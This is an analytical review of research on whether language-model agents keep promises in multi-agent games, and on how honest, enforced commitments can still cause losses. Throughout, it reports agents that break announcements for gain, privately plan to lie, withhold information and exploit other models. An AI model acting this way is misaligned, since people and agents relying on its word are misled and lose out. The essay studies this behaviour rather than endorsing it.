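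In the fishing game, each player can catch up to five fish, but if the total exceeds three per player, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. In the diner's game, players split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. In the volunteer's game, one player has to forgo $1 or everyone loses $5. The other three are a public goods game, a game about a bar that is only worth visiting if fewer than half the players go, and a joint project that pays according to the lowest effort anyone makes.

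For every combination of announcements, Shi and colleagues asked each model five times what it would do and counted its most frequent answer. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, and group size made almost no difference. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

As a baseline for these rates, a player that ignored its announcement and always ordered the expensive dish would break its word in exactly half of the diner's scenarios, because in the other half it would have announced the expensive dish. A player that never contributed to the public pot would break its word in five-sixths of the scenarios, or 83%, because only one of the six possible announcements is zero. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke their word at exactly these rates, 50% and 83%, at every group size, so nothing suggests that the announcement affected them in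 those two games.

A broken announcement need not hurt anyone. Shi and colleagues sorted the deviations by who gains and who loses, compared with keeping the announcement:

| Type | The agent | The group | Example | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Is no worse off | Announced catches of 2, 4 and 4 would destroy the lake, so the first player catches 1 | 72.9% |
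| Selfish | Gains | Loses | A diner announces the cheap dish and orders the expensive one | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Gains | With the same catches of 2, 4 and 4, the first player catches nothing | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | Does not gain | Three players announce 3 fish each, and one catches 4 and destroys the lake | 19.3% |

In the win-win example, keeping the promise would leave all three players with nothing, so counting only broken promises would penalize the model for saving the lake. The selfish type is closer to what people usually mean by breaking a promise, and the models did it about half as often as the win-win type when they had the chance.

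Each deviation is labeled on the assumption that all the other players do what they announced, but these models often don't. Suppose two players in the volunteer's game both announce that they will volunteer. If one backs out, the deviation is labeled win-win, because the other still prevents the loss. If both back out because each expects the other to volunteer, everyone loses $5.

Shi and colleagues also checked whether the models noticed that they were breaking their announcements, by having another model, GPT-5.1, score the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. In about half, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement, and in another 4% it mentioned the announcement without acknowledging any departure from it. In 30% it acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering", and in the remaining 16% it openly treated the change as a breach or a tactic.

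Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is unreflective pursuit of payoff, and that deliberate deception is less common. The scores moderately support this. Without GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, the share that failed to acknowledge any departure falls from 54% to 42%. The prompt also called for only "brief reasoning", so a model could have considered its announcement without mentioning it. The stated reasoning doesn't always match the choice, either. In one published example, Qwen3-30B argued that it should honour its announcement and catch no fish, then caught five.

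### Is an assigned promise a promise?

The models in this study read that they had announced a promise, but they had never made one, so breaking it can't show that a model promised dishonestly.

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements because, if each model had written its own, some would have made commitments that were easier to keep. A low rate of deviation might then have reflected careful wording instead of reluctance to deviate. They add that a model willing to break an assigned commitment would probably break its own as well. This doesn't necessarily follow, because people can feel bound by their own words and not by words assigned to them. But agents do inherit promises in practice, as when an assistant takes over a customer's case from another and has to decide what to do about assurances the first one gave.

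In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues used the same six games, in groups of five, but let the models write their own announcements. In each of the ten rounds, every agent first wrote a private plan, including what it would do and say. The agents then announced their moves in turn and chose their actions. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

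The first round is the closest match to the one-shot study, since no agent has a record yet. In that round, groups made up of a single model broke 70% of their announcements, averaged over the six games and the three models. So writing their own announcements did not make the models keep them. This rate isn't strictly comparable with the one-shot study's, because the models differ and an agent that chooses its own announcement can pick the most useful lie, while an assigned announcement will sometimes match what the agent wanted to do anyway.

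### Plans to say one thing and do another

Over all ten rounds, the single-model groups broke their announcements at these rates. The figures in brackets are the share of broken announcements that the agent had already planned to break, according to its private plan:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
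| Fishing | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's | 29% (5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Joint project | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Each model's honesty varied from game to game. Claude kept every announcement in the joint project but broke most in the volunteer's game. Across the table, agents had planned about four in five of the breaches before making the announcement. The clearest exception is GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's game. Shi (2026), whose master's thesis *The Structure of Deception* brings these experiments together, suggests that the model meant to volunteer when it said it would, then backed out when it saw that others had offered too.

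Shi and colleagues caution that the models' written plans may not reflect the process that produced the action, so they call the result self-reported premeditation.

Agents that keep their word don't necessarily cooperate. By the last round of the public goods game, GPT-5.2 broke only 5% of its announcements and Claude 8%. But the GPT-5.2 agents earned 5.03 each, barely above the 5.00 that players get when nobody contributes, while the Claude agents earned 6.07 out of a possible 7.50. GPT-5.2 had mostly learned to say truthfully that it would contribute little or nothing. In the diner's game, Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one. Nearly every announcement was false, yet everyone did better than in the GPT-5.2 groups.

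### False beliefs about what an announcement means

In the first round of the volunteer's game, almost every Llama agent announced that it would volunteer. None did in any of the 20 runs, and each lost $5. Each agent was probably relying on the others' offers while planning to withdraw its own. They all knew the rules and the payoffs, and any of them could have volunteered, but they misjudged how reliable the offers were. They did much better from the next round on.

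The error lasted longer when Shi and colleagues mixed models in the diner's game. With five players, everyone gets 3.00 if all order the cheap dish and 2.00 if all order the expensive one. If one player orders cheap while the other four order expensive, that player gets −1.80 and the others get 3.20 each. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Both averages are consistent with the Claude agents always ordering the expensive dish and the Llama agent ordering the cheap one about half the time.

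Shi and colleagues infer that Llama was the model that took announcements as binding, so it tended to order cheap when the GPT or Claude agents said they would. On this account, the Llama agent had correct beliefs about the payoffs and about what everyone was able to do, but a false belief about what "I'll order cheap" meant when another model said it. Shi similarly argues in the thesis that the agents faced identical payoffs but interpreted the same messages differently, and that each interpretation might work in a group that shared it.

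The false belief alone can't explain the loss. Ordering the expensive dish earns a player 3.80 more whatever the others do, so even a Llama agent that was certain everyone else would order the cheap dish would have earned more by ordering the expensive one. To lose money this way, an agent has to believe the announcement and also be willing to cooperate in return.

There is also evidence against the inference. In all-Llama groups, the agents heard one another announce the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one anyway, which is hard to reconcile with their believing the announcements. And when Shi and colleagues put two Llama agents among three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents did better, averaging 4.38, which was 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents. The models do seem incompatible, but the same model does not always lose, and the explanation in terms of beliefs is still a hypothesis.

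In the conference abstract, Shi and colleagues report payoff gaps of up to 5.00 points. This is the largest possible gap in a round of the diner's game, because everyone pays the same share of the bill and the expensive dish is worth 5 points more to the person eating it. Averaged over whole runs, the largest gap in that game was 4.49, when one GPT-5.2 agent announced after four Llama agents and earned 6.31 to their 1.82. The results table lists a gap of 8.51 for the bar game, although the text describes the gaps there as below 0.40. The 8.51 gap came from a group in which a Claude agent usually had the bar to itself while four Llama agents stayed at home. The Llama agents earned about as much as they did in all-Llama groups, so the gap didn't come from a drop in their payoffs.

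More information did not protect the Llama agent in the diner's game. Playing with four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 on average when it announced first but only 0.23 when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Its ratings of the others were also unreliable, since Shi reports that exploited agents came to place more trust in the models exploiting them. Trust may bring no gain even when it is justified. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2, both models at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive dish, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0, but they still earned 2.00 each.

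### Does the test create the plans?

In the planning stage of *When Agents Lie*, each agent states what it intends to do and, separately, what it will say in public. Asking for both may give an agent the idea of making them differ. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the high rate of premeditation came from the agents or from this procedure. They put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement to gather resources and write to one another freely. The agents had goals in the form of a story, and the prompts did not mention deception or strategy.

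Agents that all shared the same goals still deceived in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals and 19.31% for mixed groups. The competing agents had largely stopped talking and were hoarding resources, which may explain why they deceived less often than agents with shared goals. Outright fabrication became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement ran short of supplies.

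The agents planned their deception more often when they were competing. Impulsive rounds outnumbered premeditated ones by about four to one among agents with shared goals, and the ratio was roughly reversed among competing agents. Between 61% and 93% of the premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message because the agents had planned to hold something back, so checking only the messages would have missed most of the planning.

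Shi attributes the three studies' different results to the opportunities each gave the agents. In the one-shot games, the announcement was fixed before the model began playing, so the model had nothing to plan. The repeated games required an announcement in every round and included a stage for preparing it, and the models prepared false ones. In the settlement, agents could stay silent, and those that planned to deceive mostly stayed silent.

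This explanation is plausible, and it removes the apparent contradiction between "mostly unaware" and "mostly planned". However, the studies also used different models and different definitions of deception. The one-shot study scored what a model wrote while acting, whereas the repeated-game study compared a model's action with its earlier plan, so the same agent could count as unaware of its deception on one measure and as having planned it on the other. The settlement study covered only one model, and withholding information is different from breaking a promise. Isolating the effect of the planning stage would require running the same models through the same games with and without it.

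Planned deception is not a fixed property of a model in either the repeated games or the settlement. An engineer who wants to know whether two agents will keep their word to each other would therefore have to test them on something close to the real task, with the option to say nothing.

### What changes when something backs the promise

Without enforcement, an announcement is weak evidence of what a model will do. *CoopEval* compares four ways of giving agents a reason to cooperate. Six models played four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets a $2 bonus and the other pays a $2 penalty.

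Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player met a new partner every round and saw that partner's record. For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals themselves and voted on which one to use.

The scores below are payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. They measure how much of the possible gain the models obtained, which isn't quite the same as how often they cooperated:

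| Mechanism | Average with all six models equally common | Average after selection for high payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. In theory, every mechanism can support full cooperation, but everyone defecting is also still an equilibrium, so the differences between mechanisms come from how the models played. Contracts and mediation, which bind the players once they have agreed, did best. Repetition lets a player punish a partner who defects but doesn't bind anyone.

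Reputation worked worst, and giving models more information about past partners made it work even less well. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. A good record helps an agent only if others reward it. As with the announcements in the diner's game, an honest signal did little for the sender when the receiver interpreted it differently.

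The selection figures come from a simulated population in which users keep switching to whichever models earn more. All six models start out equally common, and the higher earners spread over 1,000 steps. The models don't learn, so only the mix changes. With no mechanism, selection drives out the more cooperative models and the average payoff falls. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection drives out the models that play badly under the mechanism, and the rest obtain nearly all the available gain. This is encouraging for a market in which people can see which agents do well and are free to switch. It is weaker evidence about a single meeting between two agents whose owners chose them for other reasons.

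Payoffs under contracts were also unequal, even though the average was high. The version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. This problem usually disappeared as selection removed the models that still defected.

The rise from 0.07 to 0.80 in *CoopEval* compares contracts with no promise at all, because the unmodified games had no announcement stage. It therefore doesn't show how much enforcement adds to a promise. The models also knew the true payoffs of every game, so a contract could divide the gains badly or be rejected, but it could never bind the players to a project that was worth less than they thought.

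## How can a commitment that is honest and kept still do harm?

The usual defence of a binding deal is that nobody has to accept it. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, set out the reasoning for ordinary trade: if Ann and Bob choose to trade with each other, we can infer that both are better off, so we have no reason to interfere. For commitments, the argument has three premises:

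1. The commitment device makes every party do what it agreed to do.
2. Each party accepts only deals from which it expects to gain.
3. The parties' expectations are true.

It follows that if the parties' expectations are true, every party gains on average, although bad luck will still make some deals turn out badly. Contracts, mediators and published code can help enforce a deal, but they don't make those expectations true. If the expectations are false, the argument guarantees only that everyone expects to gain.

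### The joint investment example

Two agents, A and B, can each invest in a project without knowing whether it is sound. Their payoffs are:

| | The project is sound | The project is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Both invest | 4 each | −6 each |
| Only one invests | −2 for the investor, 5 for the other | −2 for the investor, 1 for the other |
| Neither invests | 0 each | 0 each |

Both agents believe that the project is sound with probability 0.9, so each expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3 from investing together. But if B invests, A expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 from staying out. If B stays out, A gets −2 by investing and 0 by staying out. Staying out is the dominant strategy, as confessing is in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so without a commitment device neither agent invests and both get 0.

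A contract that binds both agents to invest can harm them if they overestimate the project's chance of success. Each expects 3 from the deal and 0 without it, so each signs in good faith and keeps its word. But if the true probability of success is 0.3, the deal is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 6 = −3 to each agent. Their false belief was harmless before the contract, because each did better by staying out, whatever it believed about the project or the other agent. The contract removed the option of staying out but left the false belief in place.

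If the true probability is p, the deal is worth 4p − 6(1 − p), or 10p − 6, which is positive when p is above 0.6. A false belief therefore changes the decision only when the belief and the truth are on opposite sides of 0.6. Agents that believe 0.9 when the truth is 0.7 expect 3 and get 1 on average, but they are still right to sign. Agents that believe 0.3 when the truth is 0.9 turn down a deal worth 3 to each.

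A commitment device can be worth having even if it sometimes enforces bad deals. Suppose the agents believe that every project they see has a 0.9 probability of being sound, but the true probability is 0.9 for some projects and 0.3 for the rest. On average, each agent gains 3 from a deal when the true probability is 0.9 and loses 3 when it is 0.3, so the device is worth having if their belief is right for more than half of the projects. If each agent lost 16 instead of 6 on an unsound project, they would still expect to gain 2 from each deal, but they would actually lose 10 on average when the true probability was 0.3. Their belief would then have to be right for more than five in six projects.

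A single result is weak evidence of whether the belief was true. A project with a 0.3 chance of being sound still succeeds three times in ten, and one with a 0.9 chance fails one time in ten. Repeated play gives the agents more evidence, although they don't always learn from it.

### When agents learn what a deal is worth

The same thing could happen to agents trained by differentiable commitment learning, the method of Zhu and colleagues, because they judge deals by their own learned estimates of value. Suppose two trained agents value the joint investment at 3 and no deal at 0. If the project then changes so that the deal is worth −3, both agents will still accept it until new experience changes their estimates.

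This is an inference from how the method works. Zhu and colleagues tested it in games with fixed payoffs, so the agents had time to learn what each outcome was worth. Even so, they report that inaccurate value estimates may have caused the constrained mediator to fail in their Prisoner's Dilemma test, a game with only four outcomes.

Being able to refuse a deal protects an agent better against a bad partner than against its own bad estimates, because the agent uses those estimates to decide what to refuse. Comparing the two agents' estimates wouldn't help much either, because both agents learn from the same rounds of play and are likely to make the same mistake about a project that pays them equally.

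### When the parties' beliefs differ

Suppose A thinks an event has a probability of 0.9, while B thinks it has a probability of 0.1. They sign a contract under which B pays A 10 if the event happens and A pays B 10 if it doesn't. A expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and B also expects to gain 8. But one agent's gain is always the other's loss, so their combined gain is 0. If each also pays a fee of 1 to whoever enforces the contract, each still expects to gain 7, but together they are certain to lose 2.

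Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997, first published in a journal in 2016). The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Mongin objected that the principle treats agreement the same whether people share their reasons or hold conflicting ones.

People can adopt a binding rule because some of them hold false beliefs. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which some voters want to pass an amendment and others want to block it. Each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it, so both support deciding the matter by a two-thirds vote, although at most one of these beliefs can be true.

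A mediator cannot avoid the problem by honouring whatever the parties all want. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in the 1990s, proved that when the parties' beliefs differ, a mediator that respects every unanimous preference and also maximises expected utility under its own beliefs ends up following a single party, a result called dictatorship. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts these proofs.

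*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) argues that trades based on different beliefs deserve more suspicion than trades based on different tastes. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, they can swap fruit and both be better off. Neither is mistaken, since tastes cannot be wrong. If Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one-third, they can also make a trade that both prefer. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but Ann and Bill cannot both be right.

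They propose an extra test for such deals. Everyone involved must want the deal, and there must also be some single belief that would make all of them want it if they shared it, even if none of them actually holds it. For example, a computer scientist gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but isn't willing to risk her own $1 million on it. An investor who gives it only a 30% chance funds it in return for half the profit. He gains on average if the chance is above about 18%, and she gains at any chance above zero. A shared belief of 50% would make both want the deal, so it passes even though they disagree.

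The bet between A and B fails the test because it benefits A only if the probability is above 0.5 and B only if it is below 0.5. The joint investment passes because both agents already share a belief under which they gain. The test therefore rejects a bet that costs the pair nothing in total and allows a project that costs them 6. It is designed to find deals that depend on disagreement, so it doesn't catch a mistake that both agents share.

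Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which everyone must gain according to everyone's beliefs. In their example, Ada would have to work 16 hours a day for three years on her start-up, which she thinks has a 90% chance of success. Her investor, Babbage, thinks the chance is 30%. That is enough for him to invest, but he thinks Ada is making a mistake. The deal passes Gilboa and colleagues' test but fails the stricter one. The joint investment passes both, because the two agents have the same beliefs and payoffs.

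Disagreement can be a warning. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a decision-maker whose experts all value an option at 100 but hold different beliefs. Because their beliefs differ, she doubts the figure and chooses a safe option. If the experts had all shared one false belief, she would not have had this reason to doubt them.

Even when agents agree on the odds, their combined knowledge may show that they are wrong. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses what Mongin and Pivato call "complementary ignorance". Suppose A knows that the first of three horses will lose, while B knows that the second will lose. Both give the third horse a 50% chance, so they agree that a bet on it is as good as a bet on the other two together. If they pooled what they know, they would see that the third horse must win. Similarly, A and B could each honestly consider a project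 safe if A knows only that a supplier has gone bankrupt and B knows only that the project can't do without that supplier.

### Objections to the test

Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that a deal can pass their test because of a possibility that nobody believes in. Abigail and Bart have 2 units each and can invest them in a joint product. It returns 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in one state of the world, nothing to Abigail and 3 to Bart in another, and 4 to each in a third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second, so both invest. In either of those states they end up with 3 units between them instead of 4. The deal still passes because both would want it if they thought the three states were equally likely.

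Gilboa and colleagues defend this result by arguing that at least one of the two must be wrong, so both may be, including in their shared belief that the third state is impossible. But by the same reasoning, a deal that fails the test would pass if someone added an imaginary state in which it brings everyone eternal bliss. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that whoever applies the test must define the possible states with care. Two agents seeking approval would have a reason to add states that favor their deal. An earlier proposal by Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong avoids this problem by considering only the parties' own beliefs and mixtures of them.

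Agents can also reach a bet through a series of deals that each pass. Gayer and colleagues give an example with two states, whose payoffs are:

| | First agent: state 1, state 2 | Second agent: state 1, state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| After the first deal | 2, −1 | −3, 2 |
| After the second deal | 4, −4 | −4, 4 |

The first agent is certain of state 1 and the second of state 2, so both want each deal. A shared belief that state 1 has a probability between 1/3 and 2/5 would justify the first deal, and a probability between 3/5 and 2/3 would justify the second. But no shared belief justifies moving straight from the start to the end, which is a plain bet of 4. If agents negotiate one step at a time, a check on each step could miss this bet. Gayer and colleagues also prove that a bet can't be split up this way when every deal leaves the total wealth in each state unchanged.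 Here, the first deal lowers the total in state 1 from 0 to −1.

Some critics would reject the distinction between beliefs and tastes. If a probability only describes someone's choices, a difference in belief is no more suspect than a difference in taste. If it is something anyone can measure, people who disagree only need to measure it again. Gilboa and colleagues accept neither view for events such as a war or a rise in prices, where people argue from evidence but can't settle on one figure. The joint investment example avoids this dispute by assuming a true probability of 0.3, though we are rarely given one for a real venture. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, later argued that the test may be too narrow for people who are too unsure to hold a single probability.

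Gilboa and colleagues disagree that people should be as free to act on their own beliefs as on their own tastes. They think this view has some force when people knowingly bet their own money, but find it unconvincing when a pension fund bets its members' savings. A program that signs contracts with its owner's money is closer to the pension fund.

### Was the belief false, or did the agent ignore it?

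A joint project can fail because the agents believed something false, because one of them broke its promise, or because one of them knew the project was unsound and invested anyway. To fix the problem, an engineer has to know which of these happened.

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind differentiable commitment learning, checks separately whether agents keep a commitment and whether keeping it achieves the task. The agents work in pairs in the building game Minecraft. In one task, agent A sees an order for a crafting table, while agent B sees which of them has to make it. A should hand over planks if B has to make the table, and the finished table if A does. A's message lists its own steps and the steps it wants B to take. If the two agents' plans fit together, the agents form a commitment in which A owes the delivery and B owes the remaining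 work once it receives the goods.

The software then runs two checks. The commitment counts as fulfilled if the handover took place and the promised result exists. The task counts as successful only if the result matches the original order and the right agent did each part of the work.

In one test, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues deliberately gave the agent proposing the work wrong feedback about who should make the table. The agents formed 403 commitments in 480 trials and kept every one, but no trial succeeded. With correct feedback, 419 succeeded. The design almost guaranteed that every trial with wrong feedback would fail, because the task required the right maker and the feedback named the wrong one. The harm was also slight, since the product still reached its destination. But the test does show that checking whether agents keep their commitments cannot detect this kind of error.

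In other runs, the agents had to work out the assignment from a written description, so these runs are better evidence of how often such errors arise on their own. Of the 2,198 failures after the agents had formed a commitment, 2,181 came from carrying out the wrong assignment and 17 from mistakes in carrying it out. A reputation system that recorded only broken promises would have missed more than 99% of these failures.

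The researchers could score the assignments because they had set the correct answers themselves. Their test worlds also didn't change while the agents worked. Commitments covering several steps raised success on unfamiliar types of task from 91.3% to 98.1%, but the researchers didn't measure what agents would lose by having to revise a long commitment after something had changed.

An agent that carries out the wrong assignment may have misread the description, or it may have read it correctly and chosen badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these explanations for a single agent. They had the language model gpt-oss-20b collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid. They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity, and how much it valued each situation from its moves.

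They used these estimates to calculate how far each move fell short of what the agent could expect if it knew the true state. They split the shortfall into two parts. The belief–action gap, R, is the expected value the agent gives up by not choosing the best action according to its own beliefs. The other part, I, is the expected value it would gain by learning the true state before acting.

In the joint investment, suppose B has accepted the deal and A believes with probability 0.9 that the project is sound. A expects 3 from accepting and 0 from refusing. If A could first find out whether the project was sound, it would accept only a sound one and expect 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If A decides without finding out, I is 0.6 whether it accepts or refuses, but R is 0 if it accepts and 3 if it refuses.

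So if the true probability is 0.3, A can have a belief–action gap of zero and still make a decision that loses it 3 on average. The false belief that makes the deal look good also makes A underestimate the value of checking. A thinks that finding out would be worth only 0.6, but it would raise A's average payoff from −3 to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, a gain of 4.2.

Okcu and colleagues compared the moves that the model made after reasoning with those it made when they forced it to answer at once. The averages over 3,194 decisions were:

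| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total shortfall, R + I | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty in the estimated beliefs (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, although those beliefs had become less certain, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a clearer picture of the grid. But the estimated values are weak evidence for this. In situations kept back for testing, they predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four moves would get 25% right. R may have fallen partly because the estimates describe the later moves better.

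Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about its surroundings. They describe three cases in which it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall. They also tracked its preferred move as it reasoned. It switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six of its answers about its current situation were correct. In the other 95, at least one was wrong, so a false belief may have contributed.

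The researchers caution that these measurements come from one model in one simple grid and don't identify the cause of any particular failure. But the distinction affects how an engineer should respond to a bad joint investment. If A reported that the project was probably unsound and signed anyway, better information might not have stopped it. If A sincerely reported 0.9, training it to act more consistently on its beliefs would make it more likely to sign.

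## What does a promise guarantee if an agent misjudges what it can do?

In the joint investment example, both agents were wrong about the project. An agent can be just as wrong about its own abilities and sincerely promise something it will probably fail to do. Its obligation to the other party then depends on whether it promised a result or only a proper attempt.

### Promising an attempt

Computer scientists have mostly treated a promise as a description of a future state of the world, such as the gate being open or the goods having arrived. Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, object that agents control their actions but not the results. If every action has some chance of failing, an agent that could promise only guaranteed results could promise nothing. Earlier theories therefore let an agent drop a commitment once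 it believed that the goal was out of reach or no longer worth the trouble. Durfee and Singh reply that these rules leave open how the agent should act until then, including whether it may take a step that could put the goal out of reach, when every available step may carry that risk. A promise is also worth very little if the agent can drop it whenever it finds something slightly better to do.

Their alternative is a probabilistic commitment, which is a commitment to bring about a stated condition by a stated time with at least a stated probability. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, write it as ⟨Φ, T, p⟩, where Φ is a set of target states, T is the deadline and p is the probability. The agent must follow a policy π for which

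Pr(S<sub>T</sub> is in Φ, given π and the starting state) ≥ p

Suppose a robot promises to open a gate within five steps with probability 0.9. It has to choose a policy that has at least that chance of success. If it follows the policy, it has kept its promise even if the gate's switch jams and the gate stays shut. Ignoring the switch would break the promise, even if somebody else happened to open the gate.

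The promised probability applies at the time the agent makes the promise, because bad luck can later make that probability unachievable. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an agent promises to reach a target in two steps with a probability of at least 0.8. After one step, it may land in a state from which no plan has that much chance of success. The agent then only has to continue as some policy that satisfied the promise at the outset would have.

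This leaves the agent some freedom to change its plan. In *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty*, Zhang, Durfee and colleagues mention a seller who may receive a more profitable order after promising goods to a buyer. Their method lets such an agent choose a new plan after every step, as long as the new plan matches what the agent has already done and would have satisfied the promise if followed from the start.

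An agent that wants the freedom to change course has a reason to promise less than it could deliver. In one of Durfee and Singh's examples, a switch opens a gate 70% of the time, so two tries open it with probability 0.91. A robot using the method did best by promising only 0.75, because that left it more room to react if a crowd gathered near the switch. In another example, the switch always works, but the robot can promise 0.5 because there is an even chance that it will decide the trip isn't worth it. A person who hears only "0.5" can't tell whether the robot might fail because the switch is unreliable or because it might choose not to go.

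### Who bears the risk

Suppose the joint investment is sound only if one agent, the provider, finishes a component in time. The provider makes a promise to the other agent, the recipient. If p is the provider's chance of finishing in time, investing together is worth 10p − 6 to each agent, as before. The provider sincerely estimates p at 0.84, but its true value is 0.3.

If the provider has promised only an attempt, each agent bears its own loss of 6 when the attempt fails. If it has promised the result, it might have to pay the recipient 6 in compensation, which brings the recipient back to 0 and leaves the provider with −12. On average, the two promises work out like this:

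| Promise | Chance of success | Provider | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.84 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Result, with compensation | 0.84 | 1.44 | 3.36 |
| Attempt | 0.3 | −3 | −3 |
| Result, with compensation | 0.3 | −7.2 | 1.2 |

At 0.3, the pair loses 6 on average under either promise. Compensation moves the loss to the agent that made the mistake, if that agent can pay, but doesn't reduce the total. Durfee and Singh raise another objection to relying on penalties: a recipient that knows only the penalty can't tell how likely the provider is to pay it instead of delivering, because it can't see how the provider makes decisions. A stated probability supplies this information, but the provider calculates it from its own beliefs, which may be false.

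The definition also leaves open whether p is the probability under the provider's model of the world or the true probability, which matters once those beliefs may be false. Durfee and Singh mostly avoid the question by assuming that the agent knows exactly how likely each action is to succeed and is unsure only about its rewards. If the provider is wrong about its own abilities, it keeps its promise of 0.84 under the first reading by doing everything it planned to do, but under the second it broke the promise as soon as it chose its plan. Under either reading, the promise was honest but not well founded, and the recipient invested based on a probability that was nearly three times too high.

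### Averages and worst cases

An agent that learns more about its rewards can always keep its promise by ignoring the new information, which affects only how much it values the result. The problem is harder when the agent learns that its actions don't work as expected. If it must stick to its original plan, it may have to carry out one that it now knows will fail. But Durfee and Singh warn that the promise loses its meaning if the agent can replace the plan whenever its beliefs change. In 2015 they called this an open problem.

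An agent can allow in advance for several possible environments. In the Bayesian version, it gives each environment a weight and promises the weighted average probability of success. Zhang, Durfee and colleagues developed this version for uncertainty about rewards, and the same averaging works for uncertainty about abilities. In the 2017 paper's worst-case version, the promised probability must hold in every environment the agent considers possible.

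Take a provider with two policies and two possible environments, to which it gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2:

| | Success in environment 1 | Success in environment 2 | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| Policy B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The Bayesian provider can promise 0.84 by choosing policy A, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. The worst-case provider can promise only 0.6 with policy A, but 0.7 with policy B.

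A recipient that relies on the promise of 0.84 gets only 0.6 if environment 2 is the real one, and the joint investment is then worth nothing. The worst-case promise of 0.7 doesn't depend on the provider's weights, and it makes the investment worth 1 to each agent in both environments. But it can be too cautious, because a recipient that needs a probability of at least 0.75 would reject it, even though policy A would usually have served that recipient well. Policy A has the better average whenever environment 1 has a probability above one-third, so A could still be the right choice even if the provider's weights were far from correct.

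Now suppose the true environment is a third one, in which policy A succeeds with probability 0.3 and policy B with probability 0.2. The provider's model is misspecified, and neither guarantee holds. The joint investment loses each agent 3 on average under policy A and 4 under policy B, so the cautious provider does more harm. A worst-case promise covers only the environments on the provider's list, and the provider may meet a much worse one. Adding environments helps only up to a point, because a long enough list will include one in which nothing works, and then the only promise that holds in all of them is 0.

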